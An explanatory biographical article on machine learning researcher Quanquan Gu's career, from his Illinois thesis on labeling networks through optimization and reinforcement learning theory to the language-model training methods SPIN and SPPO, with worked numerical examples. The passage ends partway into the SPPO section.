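# Quanquan Gu: a career in machine learning, from Illinois to UCLA

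## Education, Princeton and a first faculty post at Virginia, up to 2018

Quanquan Gu is a machine learning researcher and an associate professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Much of his work is theoretical, using mathematical proofs to establish when a training algorithm succeeds and how much data and computing it needs. Since 2023 he has also developed methods for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to his own page, *Quanquan Gu*, he leads the UCLA Artificial General Intelligence Lab and has more than 260 publications and 33,000 citations.

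| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| to 2007 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | Bachelor's degree in automation |
| to 2010 | Tsinghua University | Master's degree in control science and engineering |
| to 2014 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | PhD in computer science |
| 2014–2015 | Princeton University | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 2015–2018 | University of Virginia | Assistant professor |
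| since 2018 | UCLA | Assistant, later associate professor |
| 2023–2026 | ByteDance Seed | Led AI work on drug discovery |
| 2026 | Geodesic Intelligence | New company |

The Tsinghua and ByteDance entries are based on a short news item, GMT8 Press' *ByteDance's AI4S team core member Gu Quanquan reveals he will resign* (2026). The years given for Virginia and UCLA come from Academic Tree's *Quanquan Gu*, an entry in a user-maintained family tree of researchers. The Princeton years come from a profile page, me.sh's *Quanquan Gu*.

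### Training, reward and alignment

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means finding good values for them. A training objective assigns a single number to any choice of parameters, and lower is better. This number is usually the average error over the training examples, L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(w), where w is all the parameters together and ℓᵢ(w) is the error on example i. Gradient descent lowers the objective in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the length of the step.

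If a function is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), going downhill in small enough steps leads to the bottom. Nonconvex optimization, such as training a neural network, is harder because the function being minimized may have many valleys, and going downhill may not lead to the lowest one. For example, the one-parameter function L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w has a valley near w = 0.96, where its value is about 0.29, and a deeper one near w = −1.04, where it is about −0.31. Gradient descent that starts at w = 2 and takes small steps ends up in the shallower valley and stays there, because the gradient at the bottom is zero.

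In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its behavior to increase the expected total reward, without being shown the right action. A chess program has to learn this way if its only feedback is whether it won, given at the end of the game.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The error on each piece is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the piece that actually came next. The error is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example answers, often written by people. It typically uses the same measure of error on far less text, and it trains the model to answer a question instead of, say, continuing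 with a list of similar questions.

Up to 2018, Gu worked on networks, matrices and optimization. Gu's work on alignment came much later. In Gu's papers, alignment means making a model's outputs match human examples or preferences. The word is also used more broadly for making AI systems pursue what people intend. Matching human preferences does not guarantee this, since people sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

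### Tsinghua and the Illinois thesis

Gu's degrees at Tsinghua were in automation and control, but the papers from those years are about finding structure in data. UCLA's faculty profile, *Quanquan Gu*, lists five papers from 2009, all written with Jie Zhou and mostly on clustering and classification. A 2010 paper with Zhou and Chris Ding is about recommendation. Its method fills in a table of users and items using graphs that connect users to users and items to items. Such graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, became the subject of Gu's doctorate.

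Gu's doctoral adviser at Illinois was Jiawei Han, a data mining researcher. Gu's thesis, *Online and active learning of big networks* (2014), started from a practical problem. Networks on the internet are so large that it is unrealistic for people to label every node, for example by marking a page as spam or a paper as biology. Gu therefore asked which few nodes people should label so that an algorithm could predict the rest.

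Suppose there are six research papers. A, B and C all cite one another, as do D, E and F, and a single citation joins C to D. The first three are biology and the others physics, but we don't know that yet and can label only two. If we label A and B, both turn out to be biology, so the only sensible guess for the other four is biology, which is wrong for three of them. If we label A and F instead, we can score biology as +1 and physics as −1, then give each unlabeled paper the average score of the papers it is linked to by citation. B gets about 0.71, C 0.43, D −0.43 and E −0.71, so every prediction is right. Both cases use two labels, and only the choice of papers differs.

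The thesis spreads labels with a more refined existing method, learning with local and global consistency, which favors predictions that agree with the known labels and change little across links. Gu proved an upper bound on the method's prediction error. The bound includes the empirical transductive Rademacher complexity, which measures, roughly, how well the method could fit labels chosen by coin flips. If a method can fit random labels, its success on the known labels is weak evidence that it will predict the others correctly. Gu's selection rule therefore picks the set of nodes that makes this complexity smallest. The rule uses only the graph, so one can choose the whole set before obtaining any labels.

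Another part of the thesis covers the case where nodes arrive one at a time and the algorithm has to predict each label immediately. Gu measured its performance by regret, the reward a learner loses over time compared with always acting optimally. He proved a limit on regret in terms of the graph's cut size, the number of links that join nodes with different labels. In the example above, the cut size is one. The limit is most useful where neighbors tend to be alike. In a network that mostly links unlike things, such as buyers and sellers, the cut size is large and the guarantee is correspondingly weak. A variant of the algorithm requests a label only when its confidence is low, and Gu bounded both its regret and the number of labels it requests.

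The last part of the thesis gives the algorithm even less feedback. With more than two possible labels, the algorithm guesses one and learns only whether the guess was correct. If it wrongly guesses "chemistry", it still has no way to tell whether the answer was biology or physics. This is a form of bandit problem, the simplest kind of RL problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's reward (the name comes from slot machines). The learner has to balance picking options that have done well so far against trying options it has little data on. Gu's algorithm does this with an upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value and picks the highest total, so it eventually tries options it has rarely picked. Gu returned to bandits and regret bounds in his work on RL theory at UCLA.

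### The paper behind the 2024 award

In 2024, *Personalized Entity Recommendation* won the Test of Time Award at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. This is the best-known honor for Gu's work from Illinois. The paper, which was not part of his thesis, had appeared at WSDM in 2014. The award goes to a publication from ten years earlier that has had a lasting influence (Roblox, 2024). The lead author was Xiao Yu, an engineer at Roblox by the time of the award. Yizhou Sun, now Gu's colleague at UCLA, was the third of eight authors, Gu was the fourth, and Han was the last.

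Recommendation systems at the time mostly worked from a table of users and items. They used matrix factorization, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Some researchers had added information about relationships, but Yu, Ren and colleagues (2014) pointed out in their conference slides for *Personalized Entity Recommendation* that most earlier studies used only a single type of relationship. Their method uses a heterogeneous information network, a graph with several kinds of nodes and links. For films, the graph could include viewers, films, actors, directors and genres.

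Meta-paths, which are patterns of link types, make such a graph usable. The meta-path viewer–film–actor–film leads from a viewer, through a film they watched and an actor in it, to another film with the same actor. Viewer–film–director–film may suggest different films. One group of users may care about actors and another about directors. According to UCLA's *Yizhou Sun and Quanquan Gu's Paper Wins Test of Time Award*, the paper offered separate recommendation models for different groups and used the meta-paths to explain why a group received a given recommendation.

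The idea of the meta-path came from Sun's earlier PathSim paper, which won its own Test of Time Award at the database conference VLDB in 2022. The 2014 WSDM paper brought networks with many types of nodes and links into recommendation, which UCLA describes as a first. The department also credits the paper with many follow-ups in universities and industry, and with helping to make it common to treat recommendation as predicting missing links in such a network. The department is praising two of its own professors, but the conference's award also suggests that the paper was influential. The paper has eight authors, and it is hard to judge from outside how much of the credit belongs to Gu.

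### Princeton: what data allow and what computers can find

After the PhD, Gu joined Princeton's Department of Operations Research and Financial Engineering as a postdoctoral research associate. *Han Liu*, an entry in a database of computer science authors, lists Liu in the same department. Between 2014 and 2016, Gu, Liu and Zhaoran Wang wrote a series of papers together, and the work moved from networks to high-dimensional statistics, the study of data with many measurements per sample.

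One of these papers, *Sharp Computational-Statistical Phase Transitions via Oracle Computational Model* (2015), concerns the gap between what can be detected with unlimited computing and what practical methods can detect, which classical statistics ignores. Suppose each sample contains d measurements, and the question is whether they are pure noise or whether a small, unknown group of s of them varies together. With unlimited computing, one could test every possible group. For d = 1,000 and s = 10 there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about eight million years. Practical methods take shortcuts, but they need more samples as a result. For a pattern of fixed strength, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to s for exhaustive search and to s² for the known fast methods. Between these two sample sizes, the data contain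 the answer but no known practical method can extract it.

Earlier proofs that this region is real, and not just a sign that nobody has found a good enough algorithm yet, relied on unproven assumptions about the difficulty of some other problem. Wang, Gu and Liu instead restricted the algorithms they considered. In their oracle model, an algorithm has no direct access to the data. It repeatedly queries an oracle for the average of some function over the data and gets slightly inaccurate answers. The number of queries measures how much computation it uses. Many standard methods, including gradient descent, fit this description. For such algorithms, Wang, Gu and Liu proved that the gap exists without relying on unproven assumptions. Their result does not cover algorithms that use the data in other ways.

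*Statistical Limits of Convex Relaxations* (2016), by the same three authors, examines a similar question for a popular way to avoid nonconvex problems, which is to replace the hard objective with a convex one that resembles it. They showed that for a broad class of such replacements, making the problem more tractable reduces statistical accuracy. That this can happen is some reason to work on the nonconvex problem directly, which is largely what Gu did next.

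### Virginia and the turn to nonconvex optimization

Gu joined the University of Virginia in 2015 as an assistant professor, with a joint appointment in systems and information engineering and in computer science, and received a Yahoo Academic Career Enhancement Award the same year. Academic Tree lists Pan Xu and Jinghui Chen as Gu's first doctoral students, from 2015, followed by Lingxiao Wang and Xiao Zhang in 2016. All four appear repeatedly on the group's papers from this period.

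By October 2016, Gu had a slogan for his research program, which he used as the title of a seminar talk at Virginia Tech, *Blessing of Nonconvexity* (2016). In the abstract, he acknowledged that nonconvex methods are "often heuristic" and lack theoretical guarantees. He proposed to supply those guarantees, and argued that the nonconvex formulation could help a method learn more from its data and scale better. He mentioned uses in text mining, recommendation, and image and video denoising.

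Film recommendation shows why the nonconvex method scales better. A table of 100,000 users and 10,000 films has a billion entries, nearly all of them unknown. If tastes depend on, say, 20 underlying factors, the whole table can be filled in from 20 numbers for each user and each film, or 2.2 million in total. Such a table is called a low-rank matrix. The standard convex method works with the whole table, while the nonconvex method works directly with the 2.2 million numbers. This takes far less computation, but the objective becomes nonconvex because two sets of unknowns are multiplied together.

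This kind of nonconvexity can be harmless. In the simplest case, with one user, one film, one factor and a true rating of 1, the objective is (uv − 1)². The error is zero at both u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, but it is 1 at the point halfway between them, u = v = 0, so the function is not convex. However, raising u and v together from zero lowers the error at once, so the halfway point is not a local minimum, and every local minimum of this function has zero error.

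Zhang, Wang, Yaodong Yu and Gu proved the same for realistic sizes in *A Primal-Dual Analysis of Global Optimality in Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2018). Their proof covers matrix completion, or filling in a table from some of its entries, and a one-bit version in which each observed entry is only a yes or a no. In both cases, the objective has no "spurious local minima", which are valleys whose bottoms are higher than the lowest point. The one-bit result settled a question that other researchers had left open the year before, and the result for ordinary matrix completion reduced the number of observed entries needed for the guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the objective curves in a well-behaved way in the directions that matter and the information in the table isn't concentrated in a few rows or columns. There is no such guarantee for deep neural networks, and explaining why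 gradient descent works on them took a different theory, which Gu's group pursued at UCLA.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research, supported the matrix paper. In 2017 it also gave Gu a CAREER Award, its grant for promising early-career faculty. By then the group was using variance reduction to do nonconvex training with less computation. This technique corrects noisy gradient estimates with earlier gradient information.

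Gu also worked on topics outside optimization at Virginia. In 2016, Gu published a paper on bandits with Qingyun Wu, Huazheng Wang and Hongning Wang. Gu also worked with David Evans on training models without exposing private data, and with the computational biologist Jian Ma on gene networks. Gu left for UCLA in 2018. Xu, Chen and Lingxiao Wang, who had all started during the Virginia years, remained Gu's students at UCLA until 2021.

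## UCLA from 2018: the research group and its theory

Gu's group moved from the University of Virginia to UCLA in the second half of 2018. In June, Gu and two students, Dongruo Zhou and Pan Xu, still listed Virginia as their affiliation on a new paper. By November, Gu and Zhou listed UCLA. The group was called the Statistical Machine Learning Lab at UCLA and is now the UCLA Artificial General Intelligence Lab. Gu also lists two awards for 2018, a Data Science Research Award from Adobe and a Deep Learning Research Award from Salesforce.

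| Member | With Gu | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pan Xu | PhD student, 2015–2021 | Postdoc at Caltech, then assistant professor at Duke |
| Jinghui Chen | PhD student, 2015–2021 | Assistant professor at Penn State |
| Lingxiao Wang | PhD student, 2016–2021 | Research assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago |
| Difan Zou | PhD student from 2017 | Assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong |
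| Dongruo Zhou | PhD student from 2017 | Assistant professor at Indiana University |
| Yuan Cao | Postdoc until 2021 | Assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong |

The students' years come from Academic Tree, and Chen's post from Penn State's *Jinghui Chen* page. Zou, who joined the University of Hong Kong in August 2022, still works on the theory of deep learning. Xu, Chen, Wang and Spencer Frei all defended their theses between May and July 2021, and Frei went on to a postdoc at Berkeley. That year the group had eight papers accepted at ICML and twelve at NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences. Most of the group's work in these years was on optimization, deep learning theory and reinforcement learning theory.

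### Correcting a noisy gradient

The June 2018 paper was about how much computation training takes. Gradient descent uses all n training examples for every step, so with a million examples, one step takes a million gradient computations. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses one randomly chosen example, or a small batch. Each step then takes much less computation but is noisy, because a single example's gradient may point in a different direction from the average gradient.

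Variance reduction corrects the noise with gradients computed earlier. A well-known method, SVRG (stochastic variance reduced gradient), saves a snapshot w̃ of the parameters and computes the full gradient there once. It then picks a random example i at each step and uses

∇L(w̃) + ∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇ℓᵢ(w̃)

in place of the true gradient ∇L(w). Suppose there is only one parameter and the full gradient at the snapshot was 2.0. The random example has a gradient of 5.0 at the snapshot and 4.8 at the current point. SGD would use 4.8. SVRG uses 2.0 + 4.8 − 5.0 = 1.8. If the true gradient is now 1.9, the correction has cut the error from 2.9 to 0.1. It works because whatever makes this example unusual affects both of its gradients and mostly cancels out. As the parameters move away from the snapshot, less of it cancels, and SVRG eventually has to pay for another full gradient.

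Zhou, Xu and Gu (2018), in *Stochastic Nested Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization*, replaced the single snapshot with a series of older and more recent ones. Their method computes a gradient at the oldest snapshot from a large batch of examples, then adds a correction for the change from each snapshot to the next, up to the current point. The most recent snapshots are close together, so the gradient changes little between them and a smaller batch is enough to estimate the change. With a base batch of 65,536 examples, their formulas give five reference points, counting the current one, which the method updates every 256, 128, 64, 16 and 1 steps. It therefore uses the large batch only once in 256 steps.

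The table compares how many gradient computations each method needs to reach a point where the length of the gradient is at most ε. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Gradient computations | With n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | n/ε² | 1 trillion |
| SGD | 1/ε⁴ | 1 trillion |
| SVRG | n^(2/3)/ε² | 10 billion |
| Nested variance reduction | √n/ε², for n up to 1/ε² | 1 billion |

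The omitted factors are large, however. In the proof, each round of the nested method may take up to 7(log₂ n)³ times n gradient computations, and for a million examples that multiplier is about 55,000. The result describes how the amount of computation grows with the size of the dataset. It doesn't show that a particular training run would need a tenth of the computation that SVRG needs. Zhou and colleagues also left open whether another method could do better. Gu returned to variance reduction years later with MARS, an optimizer for large models.

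A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a low error, because the parameters may have settled in a shallow valley, like the one near w = 0.96 in the earlier example. This can't happen if the objective's height above its lowest value never exceeds a fixed multiple of the squared length of the gradient. Under that condition, a point with a small gradient has an objective close to its lowest value, and the paper includes a variant of the method for this case. Neural networks do not satisfy the condition in general, but the group next showed that very wide networks have a similar property near the random weights from which training starts.

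### Why gradient descent can train very wide networks

A neural network consists of layers of units. In the networks studied here, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The width of a layer is its number of units. Training adjusts the weights. Finding the best weights is intractable in the worst case, even for shallow networks, but in practice gradient descent often drives the training error to zero.

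Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that if a deep ReLU network is wide enough and its weights start at random values, both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent reach zero training error with high probability. They considered n training examples with two possible labels, and assumed that any two examples with different labels are at least a distance φ apart. The width must exceed a certain polynomial in n, 1/φ and the number of layers.

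The proof starts with the random initial weights. With high probability, the layers roughly preserve the length of each input, and examples with different labels stay at least φ/2 apart at every layer. The proof then covers all weights within a small distance of the initial ones. In this region, few units switch between on and off, and the gradient is large whenever the loss is large, so gradient descent does not get stuck at a point where the loss is high.

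The remaining step, which relies on the network's width, is to show that training finishes before the weights leave the region. If an output has to rise by 1 and 100 units share the change equally, each has to contribute 0.01. With a million units, each contributes only a millionth. In a wide enough network, a tiny change to every weight can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

Two other teams released similar theorems at about the same time, but mainly for regression, where the network predicts a number. Zou and colleagues studied classification and needed a weaker assumption about the data, since examples with the same label could be arbitrarily close together.

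The networks in the theorem are too wide for anyone to build. For gradient descent, the proof requires a width of the order of n²⁶ times the 38th power of the number of layers, divided by φ⁸. With ten training examples, the first factor is 10²⁶, while layers in real networks typically have thousands of units. SGD requires even greater width. Zou and colleagues said they would improve these exponents. In a 2021 paper, Zixiang Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu went much further, showing that the width need only grow with a power of the logarithm of n. Their result assumes that a simpler model, built from the network at its random starting weights, can separate the two classes.

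Some objections remain even for narrower networks. A network whose weights barely move from their random values learns few new features of the data, and learning useful features is widely thought to be a large part of why deep learning works. In 2025, Gu and coauthors proved convergence for infinitely wide networks whose weights are scaled differently, so that the layers do learn new features. The 2018 theorem also covers only training error, and it would hold even if the labels were random, provided the examples were far enough apart. So it helps to explain why gradient descent can fit the training data, but not why the trained network does well on new data.

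### Bandits, regret and learning to plan

The group's RL theory used two ideas from Gu's thesis, bandits and regret (the reward lost compared with always acting optimally). If the best option in a bandit problem gives an average reward of 0.8, choosing an option that averages 0.5 adds 0.3 to the learner's regret each time, or 30 over a hundred choices. An algorithm learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of choices, because its average regret per choice then shrinks toward zero.

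The thesis had also used upper confidence bounds. The standard version for options with many features assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Zhou, Lihong Li and Gu dropped this assumption in NeuralUCB, published in 2020. The algorithm estimates rewards with a neural network and computes each option's uncertainty bonus from the network's gradient. The bonus is large if the prediction depends on combinations of parameters that past choices have revealed little about. Like the 2018 result, the regret proof relies on very wide networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

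In most RL problems, unlike bandit problems, each choice affects what happens next. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. In a shop, for example, the state could be the stock level and the action could be the size of today's order. With 1,000 stock levels and 10 order sizes, there are 10 million such probabilities, far too many to learn one by one.

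A linear mixture MDP has a structure that makes this manageable. In the simplest case, the learner has d known models of how the world might behave, and the truth is a blend of them:

P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_d P_d(s′ | s, a)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and only the weights θ are unknown. If the shop has ten models of customer demand and plans over ten days, with different weights for each day, it has to learn 100 numbers instead of millions of probabilities.

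Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, asked how small the regret can be in such problems. Csaba Szepesvári, an RL theorist, was at DeepMind and the University of Alberta. The learner acts in K episodes of H steps each, or T = KH steps in total, and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. The regret is

Σₖ [V*(sₖ) − Vₖ(sₖ)]

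where sₖ is the state in which episode k starts, V* is the expected total reward of the best possible strategy from there, and Vₖ is that of the strategy the learner used.

Their algorithm is optimistic, like an upper confidence bound. It keeps track of all the weights θ that are plausible given the data, and values each action as if the most favorable of them were true. The learner then either earns a high reward or gets results that help rule those weights out. An earlier algorithm worked the same way but treated every observation equally and allowed for the largest possible noise. The new one estimates how noisy each observation is and gives the noisier ones less influence, so that an observation with four times the variance counts a quarter as much. Over a whole episode, the noise adds up to less than the earlier analysis allowed for. This lowers the bound on regret from dH^(3/2)√T to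 dH√T, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For episodes of ten steps, the bound is smaller by a factor of about 3.2.

Zhou and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem of this kind. They constructed a family of problems in which the learner moves along a chain of states, and at each one has a chance of about 1 in H of jumping to a goal state that gives a reward at every later step. The learner has 2^(d−1) actions to choose from, which differ so slightly in their chance of reaching the goal that telling them apart takes a lot of trial and error. For any algorithm, there is a problem in the family on which its expected regret is at least of the order of dH√T. The upper and lower limits on regret therefore match up to constants and logarithms, which is what "nearly minimax optimal" means. As far as they knew, theirs were the first computationally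 efficient algorithms to achieve this in RL with linear function approximation, which includes linear mixture MDPs.

Dividing the bound by T gives an average loss per step of dH/√T, so halving the loss takes four times as many steps. With d = H = 10, the average loss is 0.05 after four million steps and 0.01 after a hundred million. The formula gives 0.1 for a million steps, but the simplified bound doesn't apply there because it requires d to be at least H and T to be at least d⁴H² + d³H³, which is two million here. Below that, other terms in the full bound matter more. At a million steps they add about 0.2 per step, twice the main term.

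Such numbers are of limited help in choosing an algorithm for a real task. The bound has to cover the hardest problem in the class, and an ordinary one may be far easier, so an algorithm with a worse bound may still learn faster in practice. The constants and logarithms left out above can also outweigh a factor of 3.2. The guarantee assumes that the true probabilities are a blend of the models the learner already has, so it no longer applies if the shop's ten models all miss a holiday rush. For algorithm designers, the theorem shows that a large further improvement would require additional assumptions about the problem. The group later studied many variants, including dueling bandits, in which the learner sees only which of two options wins.

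### Covid-19 forecasts and the Sloan fellowship

In March 2020 the group launched a machine learning model to predict the spread of Covid-19. According to UCLA College (2022), the model informed predictions by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Gu's publications on Academic Tree include a 2022 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that evaluated individual and combined forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States.

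Gu was a Simons Berkeley Research Fellow in 2019 and received a Machine Learning Research Award from Amazon Web Services, which he lists under the same year. He was an Early Career Spotlight speaker at IJCAI, an international AI conference, in 2020 and received a JP Morgan Faculty Research Award in 2022.

The Sloan Research Fellowship, also from 2022, is the best known of these honors. It goes to early-career researchers and came with $75,000 over two years. Eight of that year's 118 fellows were at UCLA, which announced them on February 15, according to UCLA's *2022 Sloan Research Fellowship* (2022). Gu was an assistant professor at the time and was later promoted to associate professor.

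## The turn to aligning language models, 2023–2025

Gu, who also took a post at ByteDance in 2023, began to publish methods for language models late that year. In November, Yihe Deng, Zixiang Chen, Gu and a coauthor released Rephrase and Respond, which prompts a model to restate a question before answering it. Two self-play methods followed in 2024, SPIN in January and SPPO in May.

Some of the people who wrote these papers came from the group's theory work. Chen had worked with Gu on the width of neural networks, and Gu's publication list includes several learning theory papers with Chen, as late as 2023. Yue Wu, the first author of SPPO, had worked on bandits. Kaixuan Ji and Huizhuo Yuan co-wrote both SPIN and SPPO, and Ji also kept publishing theory.

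By late May 2024, the lab's GitHub page used its present name, the UCLA AGI Lab. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### From dueling bandits to human feedback

The group already had a theory of learning from comparisons. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one won. In *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023), Di, Jin and colleagues pointed to human feedback as a natural application. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5, but a choice between two answers doesn't depend on any scale.

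Di and colleagues describe each option by d features and give it a score, which is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. One version of this is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

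The regret in each round is the best option's score minus the average score of the two options picked. Over T rounds, the best possible bound on total regret for the hardest problems grows like d√T. Di and colleagues proved a bound that replaces T with the sum of the variances of the comparisons and adds a term of order d. If one option wins with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 if one option wins 95% of the time. The main term is less than half as large at 95% as for even matches, and it vanishes if the better option always wins. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

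Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that led to ChatGPT, starts from the same kind of data. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), Ji and coauthors treated RLHF as a dueling bandit problem and bounded both the regret and the number of comparisons. As in Gu's thesis, the aim was to ask people for fewer labels.

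### SPIN: learning to tell its own answers from the dataset's

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, needs no new comparisons at all. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, started with a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reused the prompts and answers from that training. A round of SPIN has three steps:

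1. The current model writes its own answer to every prompt.
2. A copy of the model trains to favor the dataset's answer over the one the current model wrote.
3. The copy replaces the current model, and the next round begins.

For a prompt with dataset answer y and model-written answer y′, the loss in the second step is

log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = λ [log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) − log(p_new(y′)/p_old(y′))]

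Each log-ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become since the round began, and λ scales these changes. At the start, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the first log-ratio to +2, making the dataset's answer 7.4 times as probable, and lowers the second to −3, making the model's own answer a twentieth as probable. With λ = 0.1, z is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474.

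SPIN's formula closely resembles that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO needs someone to judge the pairs, whereas SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as the preferred one.

The base model was a version of Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, that the company Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a dataset of 200,000 dialogues. SPIN used 50,000 prompts from that dataset. The table gives scores in percent. The average covers six tests, including GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

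| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1 | 26.8 | 43.7 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.2 | 25.9 | 44.4 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.8 | 35.1 | 49.2 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 55.2 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 63.0 | 38.1 | 54.9 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 |
| DPO with 62,000 judged pairs | 61.3 | 33.4 | 55.2 |

Leading models now score far higher, but the comparison between methods is still informative. More SFT on the same data made the model slightly worse, while SPIN improved it with the same data and outscored DPO in its second round. Training longer within the first round did not produce the same gains, so the new answers in each round mattered. The gains were uneven, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point.

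Chen and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as human, but by their own account UltraChat consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. A stronger model had written the answers that the small model was learning to match, although none took part in the SPIN rounds. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for self-improvement than the title suggests.

The dataset also limits how far SPIN can improve a model. Chen and colleagues proved that once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's, the loss no longer changes the model. They took inspiration from AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go decide who wins, so a player can keep improving beyond any human example, whereas SPIN treats the dataset's answer as the winner even if the model's own answer is better. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed target "inherently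 imposes a ceiling" and suggested that future work use a target that changes during training.

### Why SPIN can become unstable

In an experiment reported in *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SPIN's gains did not last. They ran five rounds of training, starting from the original Mistral-7B, which had not been fine-tuned on dialogues. SPIN's average over ten tests rose from 48.4 to 49.3 in the third round, then slipped to 48.6. Its GSM8K score rose from 37.7 to 40.3 but ended at 34.7. The team's own method, SPACE, reached an average of 52.4 and a GSM8K score of 46.0.

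One weakness of SPIN is that its loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the example above, log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.474, even though both answers would have become less probable. Wang and colleagues found that the gap widened during training while the dataset's answers lost probability. SPACE instead trains the model like a classifier that labels each answer separately as coming from the dataset or from the model. With equal numbers of both, its loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.18 for log-ratios of +2 and −3, but only to 1.32 for −1 and −6.

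Wang and colleagues also point out that if the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, SPIN's loss is constant, so the model learns nothing from that example. This case is extreme, and it is weaker evidence of a problem than the falling probabilities. Even a model that matches the dataset's distribution will usually write a different answer from the dataset's, and the SPIN proof shows that leaving such a model unchanged minimizes the expected loss.

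Another possible cause is the size of the steps. Under the ideal conditions of another SPIN theorem, each round multiplies an answer's probability by (p_data/p_old)^(1/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the dataset's probability for an answer is 10% higher than the model's, λ = 0.1 gives a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, far more than the 1.1 needed to match the dataset. Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate in their third round. In their last, they raised λ to 5, which reduces the factor to 1.02. These precautions, and a base model that had already been fine-tuned, may be why their scores kept rising.

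Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, identified a further problem with SPIN. Suppose the log-probability of the dataset's answer rises from −60 to −58, while that of the model's own answer falls from −40 to −43. SPIN's loss depends only on these changes, so it improves, but the model's own answer is still about three million times as probable. Their method compares the log-probabilities themselves. It also adds a third answer, written by the initial model, and trains the new model to prefer the latest model's answer to that one, so the new model still has something to learn after the gap between the latest answers and the dataset's has closed. With a quarter of the examples, the method matched or beat SFT on the full set.

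Most of the triplet paper's authors also worked on SPACE, so the two papers' findings are not independent. But SPACE cites two earlier studies by other teams that also found SPIN unstable.

### SPPO: preferences that go in circles

SPIN requires good answers to imitate. If only prompts are available, a judge has to decide which answers are better, and the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score, cannot represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every comparison when the true figure is 67%.

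*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cited psychological evidence that individual choices can also be inconsistent in this way, and a 2023 finding that models that predict preferences pair by pair can be more accurate than Bradley–Terry reward models. Gu's group worked on the project with Zhiqing Sun and Yiming Yang of Carnegie Mellon University.

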